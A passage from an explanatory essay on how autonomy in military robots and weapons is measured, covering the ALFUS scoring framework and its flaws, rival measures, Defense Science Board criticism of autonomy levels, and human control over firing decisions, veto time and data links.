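
The published rule divides by the number of metrics rather than the sum of the weights, so the result is not quite a weighted average. Dividing by 2.2, the sum of the weights, would give about 7.1. Under the published rule, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would score 11 overall, on a scale that stops at 10. Requiring the weights to add up to a fixed total would have removed the problem, but the group left open whether to do so.

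ALFUS left the choice of weights to the user. Huang and colleagues discussed linear scales, logarithmic scales and weights that change during a mission, but had no guidelines for choosing among them. For the time being, they allowed only weights of 0 and 1 for metrics, with 0 meaning "irrelevant", and only 1 for subtasks. The weight of 1.2 in their own spreadsheet breaks this rule. A user who gives a metric a weight of 0 also has to leave it out of the count, or it will lower the result.

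Volume II recommends using the lower of two scores, instead of their average, when one capability limits the other. For example, a robot that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its tactical software is. Huang's slides, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, compare three rules for scoring mission complexity. Adding all the scores and rescaling them is simple, but a respectable 7 can hide one very poor result. Taking the lowest score is safer for the buyer but makes systems expensive, since every component has to meet the standard. The third rule, which Huang marks with a question mark, is a compromise that adds the scores within each of the four steps of the observe-orient-decide-act loop and then takes the lowest of the four totals.

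The summary table defines levels 0 and 10 and groups the levels between them into three bands. Users define the individual levels within each band.

| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Teams of teams, planning entirely in real time | Fewest workable choices, least margin for error | Almost no human interaction |
| Upper band | Team missions, much real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex, adversarial | People set strategic goals and interact 6 to 35 percent of the time |
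| Middle band | Tasks for one vehicle, limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple | People set tactical goals, approve decisions and interact 36 to 65 percent of the time |
| Lower band | Tasks for a subsystem | Static and simple, with some risk | People decide, provide waypoints and interact 66 to 95 percent of the time |
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

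### One robot in two places

Suppose a small tracked robot has to carry medical supplies two kilometers to an aid post. The first subtask is driving the route, and the second is finding the post and parking. A tester scores each subtask on two metrics per axis, and every weight is 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Axis | Metric | Road: drive | Road: park | City: drive | City: park |
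|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Decisions to make | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Mission complexity | Planning on the move | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Environmental complexity | Tightness of passage | 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Environmental complexity | Rate of change | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Human independence | Time without intervention | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Human independence | Share of plan the robot makes | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

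A 9 for time without intervention means that the operator was busy for 10 percent of the drive, while a 2 means 80 percent. Human independence for driving in the city is therefore (2 × 1 + 4 × 1) / 2 = 3. For parking there it is (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 1, and the average for the whole mission in the city is 2. The other scores work in the same way:

| | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
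|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Damaged city | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The robot has the same sensors and software in both places. On the open road, it follows the lane and stops when it arrives, and the operator rarely has to help. The mission and the environment are both harder in the city, where rubble blocks the streets, the map is out of date and dust obscures the camera's view. The robot can complete that trip only if the operator steers it around obstacles most of the way.

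A buyer can use the three scores to write a requirement, such as human independence of at least 7 in an environment of level 7. This robot would fall five levels short. Huang and colleagues suggest that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the system has. They offer this as a postulate, without data. The gap also can't account for all the risk, because they accept that some may remain when a system meets every requirement.

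### Where the scoring breaks down

In the example, a blocked street counts toward both environmental complexity, because the passage is tight, and mission complexity, because the robot has to plan a new route. The working group knew that these two axes overlapped and considered merging them, but kept them separate because most members found three axes clearer. The group also couldn't agree on whether a mission's complexity depends on who performs it. One side argued that people and machines break the same job into different subtasks, while the other replied that the job makes the same demands on whoever does it. A user has to pick one of these positions before starting step 2, and two users who pick differently will get different scores for the same robot.

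The weights cause a similar problem. Suppose the tester decides that tightness of passage matters more than rate of change and raises its weight to 1.2. Under the published rule, the environmental score for driving in the city rises from 8 to (9 × 1.2 + 7 × 1) / 2 = 8.9, but a true weighted average would be only 8.1. Most of the increase occurs because the rule divides by the number of metrics instead of the sum of their weights.

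Some of the scales are subjective even before anyone applies a weight. For instance, the group proposed to rate the operator workload metric as low, medium or high. Huang and colleagues asked whether to judge workload by the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks or the time the operator can spend looking away, but didn't answer. They had renamed one axis from "environmental difficulty" to "environmental complexity" because difficulty seemed too subjective, but which of two places is more complex still depends on the vehicle. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that would stop a small one, while the small one can use a bridge too narrow for the large one.

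Workshop members asked whether an ant and a robot have the same level of autonomy if neither needs human help. In Volume II, the two can have the same score for human independence, and the other two axes provide the context. Huang and colleagues were unsure whether comparing different programs would be feasible.

An ALFUS score applies to one mission in one environment, so a general rating for a vehicle might require a breakdown of all its missions in every environment it has to work in. Huang and colleagues said this would take "an enormous amount of effort". A modest hypothetical program with 10 missions, 6 subtasks in each, 5 environments and 17 metrics would need 5,100 scores. Most of them would depend on field trials, which could have to be repeated after a major software update.

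The summary level is quick to read but leaves out much of the detail. An appendix to Volume II tries out a single index that gives each axis 0 to 3 points depending on its band and adds them up. If each band covers three levels, the robot on the open road gets 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and in the damaged city it gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The score is higher in the city even though a person did most of the driving there. A system might deserve some credit for coping with hard conditions, but a commander with few operators to spare would be misled by a 6. A machine under full remote control could reach the same total with 3 + 3 + 0. Most of the working group thought a single index oversimplified, and the appendix presents it only as a hypothesis.

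### Who used it

The group's first client was Future Combat Systems, a very large Army modernization program that included the biggest family of robots the Pentagon was then planning. The program took a vocabulary from ALFUS, and its contractors defined five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. The levels are based on how much of the sensing, planning and acting the machine does, so they cover only human independence and leave out the other two axes. The Pentagon canceled Future Combat Systems in 2009.

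Other early users also adopted the terms more than the scoring. Huang and colleagues report that two ASTM International standards, a Pentagon safety guide for unmanned systems and a Homeland Security program for search-and-rescue robots had adopted or cited the terminology volume. Huang (2008) added terms for rescue and manufacturing in a new edition of that volume, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, and cited such uses as proof that it was achieving its purpose. That claim is fair for the vocabulary, but the scoring spreadsheet had less success because its developers stopped updating it while they waited for agreement on the metrics.

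In January 2008 the work moved to SAE International, where it became a committee on performance measures for unmanned systems. NIST's project page, *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* (2010), is still online but has a notice that the agency no longer updates it. Messina, who co-wrote Volume II, returned to the subject with Bostelman in *A-UGV Capabilities*, which sorts driverless industrial ground vehicles into automatic, automated and autonomous ones and recommends levels for each.

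### Rivals and successors

The main rival to ALFUS was meant to avoid field trials. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011) proposed testing a ground vehicle's components by themselves, without reference to any mission or environment. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, developed the idea into a measure called non-contextual autonomous potential (NCAP).

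NCAP first gives a machine a level from 0 to 3. A drone that only collects sensor data is at level 0. It reaches 1 if it also builds a model of its surroundings, 2 if it also makes plans, and 3 if it carries them out without help. A second score measures the quality of the machine's components. In *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021) calculated both scores for seven small drones, using ten features such as flight time, camera resolution and weight. They compared five ways of combining the features. One drone came first every time, but the ranks of the others changed with the method. When all features were weighted equally, a drone labeled B ranked second by one method and last by three others.

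Two of the three drones at level 0 also had better component scores than most of those at level 3, because a remotely piloted drone can have an excellent camera and a long range. The original NCAP added the two scores together. Hertel and colleagues plotted them on separate axes, which is closer to the ALFUS approach. NCAP takes much less work to apply than ALFUS, but it would give the supply robot the same score on the road and in the city.

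Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, tried to account for the mission without testing every case. Their measure, Mission Performance Potential, keeps the autonomy level separate and predicts how well a machine will perform a set of missions at that level. They compared a prediction for a drone tracking a target with the results of field tests.

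The most direct attempt to make ALFUS practical is *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments*, by Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023). They thought ALFUS was strong in theory but unclear about how to apply it to real machines. They flew seven small drones through corridors, doorways and windows, and tested how well the drones took off, landed and inspected a room. They combined the results using fuzzy logic, which lets a measurement count as partly "low" and partly "medium", so that a small change in lighting or speed doesn't move a drone into another category.

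Their results show that the three axes can be hard to apply even in a small trial. The team had no data on human independence, so it set that axis to its lowest value, full remote operation, in every test. Some drones still received a perfect autonomy score of 1.0 for landing. A buyer can use those scores to judge which drone handles well, but not how much it does without its pilot. The overall ranking is also misleading, because some drones missed tests while under repair. The highest overall score, 0.95, went to a drone with results only for take-off and landing, while one that completed all six tests got 0.85.

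ALFUS and these later methods require access to the machine, its design or its operators. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) outlines a way to estimate a system's level from behavior an outsider can observe. One proposed use is defense against hostile autonomous systems, whose owners won't provide a task breakdown or a record of how often the operator stepped in.

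## Why one number cannot describe a system

Critics of autonomy levels give three reasons why no single number can describe how autonomous a system is, though buyers and commanders often want one. First, a person can control some functions of a machine while the computer controls others, and control of each function can shift during a mission. Second, systems that differ on several properties have no natural order, so any total depends on the weight someone gives each property. Third, a scale with full autonomy at the top encourages engineers to improve the computer when the real weakness may be in how people work with it. The first two reasons rest mostly on logic, while the third is a claim about how real programs went wrong, and the evidence for it is thinner.

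### Functions that change hands

Take a hypothetical drone with good target-recognition software that has to ask an operator before it fires. Over one mission the work might divide like this:

| Phase | Flying | Looking for targets | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off and transit | Machine | Nobody | Locked |
| Search | Machine, on a route the operator can change | Machine marks candidates, operator checks them | Locked |
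| Attack | Machine | Operator confirms the target | Machine, once the operator approves |
| Radio link lost | Machine, returning to base | Nobody | Locked |

During the attack the drone is near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for flying and in the middle of it for firing. The Defense Science Board noted in 2012 that a system can be at more than one level at any stage of a mission. Jeffrey Caton's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the U.S. Army War College, gives a simpler example: an operator may be steering a camera by remote control while the aircraft flies on autopilot. Caton was objecting to a Pentagon rule that an aircraft cannot be autonomous and under remote control at the same time.

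Averaging a drone's autonomy over a mission can hide the human's role. If the drone flies itself for ten hours and an operator spends ten seconds approving a strike, a person is involved for about 0.03 percent of the mission. Measured by time, the drone is almost entirely autonomous, even though a human made the decision most people care about.

Levels work much better if they rate only a weapon's critical functions, but the right rating can still change between phases of a mission. Suppose the same drone could attack certain types of target without approval once it lost its radio link. A human would be in the loop for firing until the link failed, and out of the loop afterwards. Officials deciding whether to approve the drone could sensibly record the highest degree of delegation it ever reaches, but that label would describe it badly for most of its flights.

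### Why the total depends on the weights

Now suppose we fix the phase and the function and score two weapons from 0 to 10 on two properties. One is human independence in the decision to fire. The other is machine complexity, meaning how elaborate the path is from sensor input to action. The scores here are invented:

| | Human independence | Machine complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | 10 | 1 |
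| Recognition drone that needs approval to fire | 2 | 8 |

The mine is an unsupervised switch, while the drone runs elaborate software but has to wait for permission. To say which is more autonomous overall, we have to combine the scores, and the usual way is a weighted average:

total = w × human independence + (1 − w) × machine complexity

Here w is the weight on human independence, between 0 and 1. The landmine's total is 1 + 9w and the drone's is 8 − 6w. With equal weights (w = 0.5), the landmine scores higher, 5.5 to 5.0. With w = 0.4, the drone scores higher, 5.6 to 4.6. The totals are equal at w = 7/15, or about 0.47, so a small change in the weights around that point reverses the ranking without any change to either weapon.

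Other ways of combining the scores also give conflicting rankings. Ranking the weapons by their lower scores puts the drone ahead, 2 to 1, while ranking them by their higher scores puts the landmine ahead, 10 to 8.

Even if everyone agreed on equal weights, the ranking would be unreliable. The drone's complexity score of 8 shows that it is more complex than something that scores 7, but usually not how much more complex. Another engineer could give the same drone a 10 and leave the mine at 1. Both engineers would agree on which weapon is more complex, but the drone's total would rise to 6.0 and it would rank above the mine.

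One system ranks above another under any set of positive weights if it scores at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. A loitering munition with the drone's software and no need for approval might score (10, 8), which would rank it above both the drone and the mine. Many pairs don't meet this condition, and they have no ranking until someone picks the weights.

Another defensible way to pick weights is to test how well they predict an outcome. Lenders combine a borrower's debts and payment history into one credit score, and they can check the weights against who repaid. Weights for weapons could likewise be chosen to predict mistaken attacks or the cost of testing. That would require a great deal of data on failures, which militaries don't publish and may not have. The resulting score would also measure risk or cost, so calling it "autonomy" would confuse people.

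*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion using two different properties. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more of the first than the second. They could do a good deal by themselves, but a large team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have been so expensive. The paper calls this under-reliance. It calls the opposite case, in which a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust. Averaging the two properties could give both kinds of machine the same score, although the first should have more freedom and the second less.

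Self-sufficiency is a separate property from complexity. A thermostat is simple but fully self-sufficient indoors, while a complex recognition system may fail in snow. Adding this third property would make the description of the drone more accurate, but it would also make a single total even more arbitrary.

### The case that levels mislead designers

The best-known criticism of levels came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels, called them "counter-productive", and recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels. Its main complaint was that levels focus attention on the computer, when military results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. A program manager with a roadmap of levels will ask what functions the software needs to reach the next one. According to the Board,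 this produces machines that perform specific functions well but are brittle, meaning that they fail when conditions differ from what the designers expected. The services then have to use people to make up for what the machines can't do.

The Board also thought the roadmap planners had misread Sheridan's scale, which it saw as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are sharing work at a given time. The planners had taken the scale to mean that autonomy is the handover of a complete task, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that the levels are separate steps of increasing difficulty. They then turned those steps into development milestones.

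Sheridan seems to agree. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as writing in 2018 that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He also gave the US road-safety agency's categories for automated cars as an example of levels that don't suit their context. Still, a misreading of Sheridan can't explain every scale, since Clough's Autonomous Control Levels ranked aircraft by ability.

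The Board gave several examples of poor design. Two soldiers often operated one small drone, one flying it and the other watching raw video. The Board thought existing software on an ordinary laptop could let one person handle several such drones part-time. The number of analysts had risen 30 percent because Predators were collecting more data, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Planners had expected to keep about 20 drone patrols in the air, and when demand rose to 85 around the clock, a single patrol commonly needed 170 people to support it.

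These examples show that unmanned aircraft can take a lot of people to run, but they don't show that levels were to blame. The Board named other causes, including the rush to get drones into Iraq and Afghanistan and a procurement system designed for hardware. Some of the examples even suggest that pursuing higher levels would have helped. The Board estimated that the Pentagon could save 30 percent of the cost of operating Predators by letting the aircraft take off and land by themselves, which would have counted as progress on a scale of levels. The Board had no comparison between programs that used levels and programs that didn't, so its criticism is best read as a warning about where designers look for improvements.

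A scale that ranked drones by how well they flew themselves would have put the wrong one first after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Rescue squads flew about 600 drone flights there. In *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher who co-chaired the Board's task force, explains that the squads passed over the model with the most advanced automatic obstacle avoidance. They preferred drones that were reliable, easy to carry and recharge, and usable indoors and out, by day and by night. Only the mapping flights were autonomous, and people still had to process the images by hand. Murphy concluded that flying was the easy part, and that it was hard to process the data and get it quickly to the people who needed it.

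### What the Board proposed instead

The Defense Science Board wanted designers to examine a system from three angles instead of using levels. It called this approach a "candidate" framework, meant as a starting point.

The *cognitive echelon* view classifies a system by whose work the machine does. The lowest echelon is the pilot and sensor operator, who control a vehicle. Above them, a section or team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. At the top, a mission commander and staff assess the whole situation and prepare for contingencies. The Board found that the Pentagon had put most of its effort into the lowest echelon, although commanders were still assigning dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand.

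The *mission timeline* view describes when the machine does the work. A mission has initiation, implementation and termination phases, and a function may belong with the computer in one phase and with a person in another. Most existing autonomy served the routine middle of the mission, such as flying between waypoints. Planning before take-off, changes of plan and the return home received less attention.

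The third view consists of five trade-offs, each with signs that a design has gone too far one way:

| Trade-off | What the designer balances | Typical harm | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best results in expected conditions against coping with surprises | Brittleness | Surprising breakdowns; more staff or training than promised; creeping costs of complexity |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | The system sticks to a wrong plan | Missed early signs of trouble; a plan that no longer fits; improvised replanning that overlooks constraints |
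| Impact | Central against distributed control | Expensive coordination | Underused vehicles; too much or too little trust in them; unnoticed side effects; micromanagement |
| Perspectives | Local detail against the overall picture | Too much data and slower decisions | People working out slowly what they should see at a glance; important events that are hard to find |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | People and machines stop cooperating well | Avoidable friendly-fire deaths; failures blamed on "human error"; groups passing risk or blame to one another |

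Suppose engineers give the recognition drone better software, which finds three times as many possible targets. On a capability ladder, this is an improvement or no change. Under the Board's framework, a reviewer would instead start by asking which echelon gets the extra work. The sensor operator may have less video to watch, but the team leader has three times as many candidates to check. The timeline view shows that the extra checking comes just before an attack, when there is least time for it. Under "perspectives", the reviewer would look for operators who can't pick out the important alerts. A cautious buyer might then fund a better way to sort alerts before buying software that produces more.

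The framework is good for raising such questions, but a buyer can't use it to rank two drones or decide how much brittleness is acceptable. The Board wanted a formal measure of brittleness but didn't have one. Its text is also a little careless, with one list swapping the descriptions of "impact" and "perspectives", although the table and the longer discussion are consistent.

The Board also partly relied on a single scale. It described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to delegation with only high-level oversight, which removes the discrete levels but keeps the single dimension. It also told commanders that there are "no fully autonomous systems", just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. That statement covers both a landmine and a closely watched drone, and it hides the important difference in how much humans supervise them.

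### The seven myths

The 2013 paper by Bradshaw and colleagues was a direct response to the Board's report and mostly a defense of it. They listed seven beliefs they wanted engineers to drop:

1. Autonomy has only one dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps.
3. Autonomy is a "widget", a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. Autonomous systems really are autonomous.
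5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to work with people.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human effort.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

They added several complaints about levels to the Board's. A scale of levels treats very different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as interchangeable. It encourages people to think of activities as a sequence when many happen at once. It also gives designers little help in turning a chosen level into software. They pointed out that the levels are not always in order, since it can be unclear whether one action is "higher" than another.

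The fourth and sixth myths are the most useful for thinking about weapons. No machine or person is competent in every situation, and Bradshaw and colleagues note that even a Navy SEAL depends on a team. But almost any machine looks autonomous if its task is narrow enough. Calling a weapon autonomous is therefore not very informative unless one also states its task and surroundings.

The sixth myth is mistaken because automating a task changes the rest of the job. A household robot may do a chore by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, watch it and step in when it gets stuck. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that organizations use any improvement to do more work at a faster pace. The rise from 20 to 85 drone patrols fits this law well. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018)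 later warned military buyers against the related beliefs that automation reduces errors and the need for staff and training.

The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. It is not independent support for the Board, because one of its four authors, David Woods, had served on the task force. The last myth is also fairly easy to reject, since few engineers would claim that full autonomy is *always* desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimizing human involvement makes sense in some jobs, such as parts of manufacturing.

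### The 2018 dispute

Researchers who study how people work with automation also debated levels of automation, in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The debate opened with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber questioned some of the assumptions behind levels but wanted to improve the levels. He asked for detailed descriptions of how people respond at each one, so that designers could foresee the effects on workload, performance and awareness in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. His example was the levels for automated cars.

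Two respondents, Jamieson and Skraaning, thought this was a waste of effort. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they doubted that existing data on human performance could support design decisions in complex workplaces, and asked why the field seemed "wedded to a model of questionable predictive value".

Christopher Wickens, who had helped devise the four-stage model of 2000, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that a model of the trade-offs at different "degrees of automation" could answer some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified it in some places and elaborated it in others. A degree of automation combines the stage and the level, so a system has a higher degree if it takes over later stages or does more within each. Some pairs of systems still cannot be ranked this way, such as one that does nearly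 all the analysis and none of the acting and another that does a little of both.

The most practical defense of levels came from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. She treats a level as a usable shorthand for how a person and a machine share a single function. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, a designer chooses which function to automate, how far and when. The levels range from fully manual control to help with carrying out a task, help with deciding, supervisory control and full automation. The level can change during a mission.

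Endsley's version avoids most of the objections in this section. It doesn't rate the whole vehicle, and it allows functions to pass between the operator and the machine. It also doesn't need to add human independence to machine complexity, because it covers only how the work is divided. "The operator must approve each shot" describes one function and is short, clear and easy to check. But Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether knowing the level lets a designer predict how well the operator will perform. A level can be a good shorthand and still predict performance poorly, so answering their question requires experiments with operators.

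### What the Pentagon did with the framework

The Defense Science Board wanted program managers to use its framework when writing requirements and when designing and reviewing systems. The Pentagon seems to have taken up parts of the idea without making the framework a standard method, and no public directive appears to require it.

The clearest sign of interest dates from March 2015, when Jon Bornstein, who led the Pentagon's autonomy research group, briefed industry on its plans. The first substantive slide in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) lists the Board's three views and says that the Pentagon "should embrace" them. The rest of the briefing divides a research portfolio with a $149 million budget into machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing. It doesn't organize the program by echelons, timelines or trade-offs,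 but the area on interaction does reflect the Board's main concern, as it includes research on trust and on adjusting who makes decisions as a mission changes.

By 2016, the Defense Science Board had turned to other topics. The chapters of its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) deal with trust, faster adoption, military demand and new technology, and the table of contents has no entry for the 2012 framework. In *Autonomous Horizons*, the U.S. Air Force also called for a new approach to designing autonomous systems. Its reasons were similar to the Board's and included the extra workload that complex automation creates and the difficulty of trusting it to the right degree.

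Ordered scales also proved hard to give up. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons defined named categories, and when Caton drew them for the U.S. Army War College in 2015, he arranged them by "increasing level of autonomy". He let the categories overlap because parts of one system may operate in different modes during a mission.

Husar and Stracener tried to put the Board's framework into mathematical form in *Autonomous System Reference Framework and Early Design Decisions* (2014). They represented a system as an arrow on a chart, with machine automation on one axis and human interaction on the other. The arrow's length is its "system autonomy", and a design passes if the arrow is long enough for the mission. The angle shows how the work is divided, but the test uses only the length. A machine that depends completely on its operator, at (0, 1), and one that needs no operator,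 at (1, 0), both have arrows of length 1. The length may show whether the person and the machine can do the job together, but it doesn't show how they divide the work.

Murphy was still recommending the Board's 2012 framework about a decade later, after the Surfside collapse. Murphy concludes that designers need a framework of this kind and calls the Board's a "good start".

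## The human's role in the control loop

Critics of numbered levels still needed some way to describe weapons that differ in several respects at once. The best-known proposal came in February 2015 from Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argue that people use "autonomy" for three different things:

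- the command-and-control relationship between the person and the machine
- the complexity of the machine
- the type of decision that people hand over to it

They call these dimensions independent, meaning that a designer can change one without changing the others. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, a shorter article from the same month, Scharre (2015) concluded that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term and suggested asking whether a machine has enough autonomy for its job. By that standard, Global Hawk already had enough autonomy, because nobody had to fly it by hand.

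The dimensions are logically independent, but in practice they often vary together, because militaries are most willing to let a machine fire by itself when the threat is fast and easy to recognize. This doesn't undermine the scheme, which only requires that someone can describe each dimension separately. A bigger limitation is that Scharre and Horowitz give no scoring rules, so two people can agree on the dimensions and still disagree about how to rate a particular weapon.

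They also assumed that autonomous weapons, with rare exceptions, didn't yet exist, and that a definition covering many weapons already in service would almost certainly be wrong. That keeps the discussion on future weapons, which worried most campaigners. But it decides in advance whether many existing weapons are autonomous, a question the dimensions could help to answer. A naval gun that fires without approval has the same relationship to its crew whether it was built in 1980 or 2030.

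### Three positions, five levels

Scharre and Horowitz describe the first dimension by whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. "In the loop" is the most loosely defined of the three. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace research institute ICIP, points out that it could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or just programming a weapon for a mission. The term covers both an operator who studies a building for an hour and one who clicks "approve" after two seconds.

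Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wanted to separate these cases. He drew on older research on supervisory control in *Staying in the loop* (2016). *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), a short guide for diplomats, lists and assesses five levels of control, with level 1 giving people the most control.

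| Sharkey's level | Loop position | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In | Ideal |
| 2. The program lists targets and a human chooses | In | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3. The program selects a target and a human must approve | In | Unacceptable |
| 4. The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | On | Unacceptable |
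| 5. The program selects and attacks without a human | Out | Unacceptable |

Three of the five levels are "in the loop", and Sharkey accepts only two of them. His reason is psychological. Deliberate reasoning is slow, takes attention and breaks down easily under stress, while automatic reasoning is fast. Automatic reasoning works well for riding a bicycle, but in targeting, Sharkey warns, it leads operators to suppress doubt, invent intentions, favor whatever the computer has suggested and ignore missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may look hostile to an operator who hasn't looked around and seen the wolf attacking the man's goats.

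At level 3 the operator sees the computer's answer before forming one, so the easiest thing is to agree with it. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to the computer *automation bias*. It can also affect level 2. Sharkey is especially wary of ranked lists, because a hurried operator may simply take the top entry.

Sharkey's levels describe both who does what and, in some cases, how well the human must deliberate. Level 1 requires the human to think carefully and understand the situation, while level 3 requires only that the human approve. An operator at level 3 who has an hour, independent information and no pressure to agree might deliberate better than a tired operator at level 2. The ranking is a reasonable guess about which arrangements encourage thought, but an assessor would still need to check the time and information operators actually get.

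Sharkey's level 4 also covers only weapons whose supervisor has a limited time to veto an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) broaden it to any weapon that selects and engages targets under a supervisor who can override it and abort the attack. The broader level includes slow-moving situations in which the supervisor has plenty of time to step in, but, like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it doesn't distinguish a useful veto from a nearly useless one.

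### A time budget for the veto

Whether a veto is real depends partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 9 km away, and the ship has to engage it by the time it is 1.5 km away. The missile has 7.5 km to cover in between. The time a person has to make a judgment is

time left = (detection distance − engagement distance) / speed − delays

The delays below are illustrative and include the time for the software to classify the object, for a warning to be displayed, and for the operator to notice the warning and press a button.

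| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 7.5 km | 25 s | 8.3 s |
| Classifying the object | −4 s | −4 s |
| Displaying the warning | −1 s | −1 s |
| Noticing it and pressing the button | −3 s | −3 s |
| Left for judgment | 17 s | 0.3 s |

An operator with 17 seconds might check whether a friendly aircraft is due on that bearing, but 0.3 seconds is too short to check anything, even though the system has the same veto button and the same rating on every autonomy scale. The radar would have to detect the faster missile at 24 km to give the operator 17 seconds. The operator also has to divide attention between missiles, so four slow ones arriving together leave only about four seconds each.

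If a missile is approaching a ship and the operator hesitates, a system that needs approval doesn't fire and the missile gets through, while a system that the operator can only veto fires. Navies and armies therefore tend not to require approval for defense against fast attacks. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a human-supervised automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time for a person to respond.

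The supervisor of such a system can realistically control only its mode. A crew can switch the weapon off when friendly aircraft approach, or stop it after it has fired at the wrong thing once. This control is valuable, but it differs from the ability to veto the first wrong shot. The term "on the loop" covers both, so an assessor should say which the crew has.

Workload, like missile speed, can limit the time an operator has for each decision. An operator who has to clear 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, even if none poses an immediate threat. The organization sets this limit and could extend it by asking for fewer targets or assigning more people.

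### When the data link fails

A supervisor far from the weapon needs a working data link. Distance adds delay, and over a satellite link a second or more can pass between the camera capturing an event and the weapon responding. If the link fails completely, what the weapon does depends on how its software handles a lost signal.

If a weapon loses contact with its human supervisor, it holds its fire if it needs approval to shoot, but carries on if it is designed to shoot unless someone objects. In the second case, the supervisor has moved from on the loop to out of it, possibly without knowing. Designers can prevent this by making the weapon stop unless it keeps receiving a signal from the control station. However, an enemy could then stop the weapon by jamming the signal, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

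A high average link reliability can be misleading. A link might work for 95 percent of flight time but fail mostly in the last few kilometers, where the jammers and targets are, so the operator would supervise few of the attacks.

It also matters whether the operator chose the target before the link failed. An operator who did has lost only the ability to call off the strike, but if the weapon then picks a target by itself, no person has chosen that target. Scharre drew roughly this line in 2015, writing that aircraft without communications could already strike fixed targets that people had programmed in, while targets of opportunity would still require a human in the loop. Since then, according to Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), reports from Ukraine have described loitering munitions that use force without human approval in the last stage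 of flight. These reports don't always make clear whether an operator had already picked the target.

Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that, under the US definition, an autonomous weapon doesn't become semi-autonomous just because an operator can override it. The category depends on whether the weapon can select targets by itself. It therefore stays the same if the link to the operator is lost and the override stops working, although the risk to anyone near the target may be very different.

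### Performance when the automation fails

An operator who has time and a working link has a chance to catch a mistake. Experiments have tested how often operators do so, but researchers disagree about what the results show.

The main evidence for concern is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the degrees from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means the result always rises with automation, −1 means it always falls, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

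| Outcome | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' own rating of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore went with better results and a slightly lighter workload when the automation worked, and with worse results when it failed. The researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

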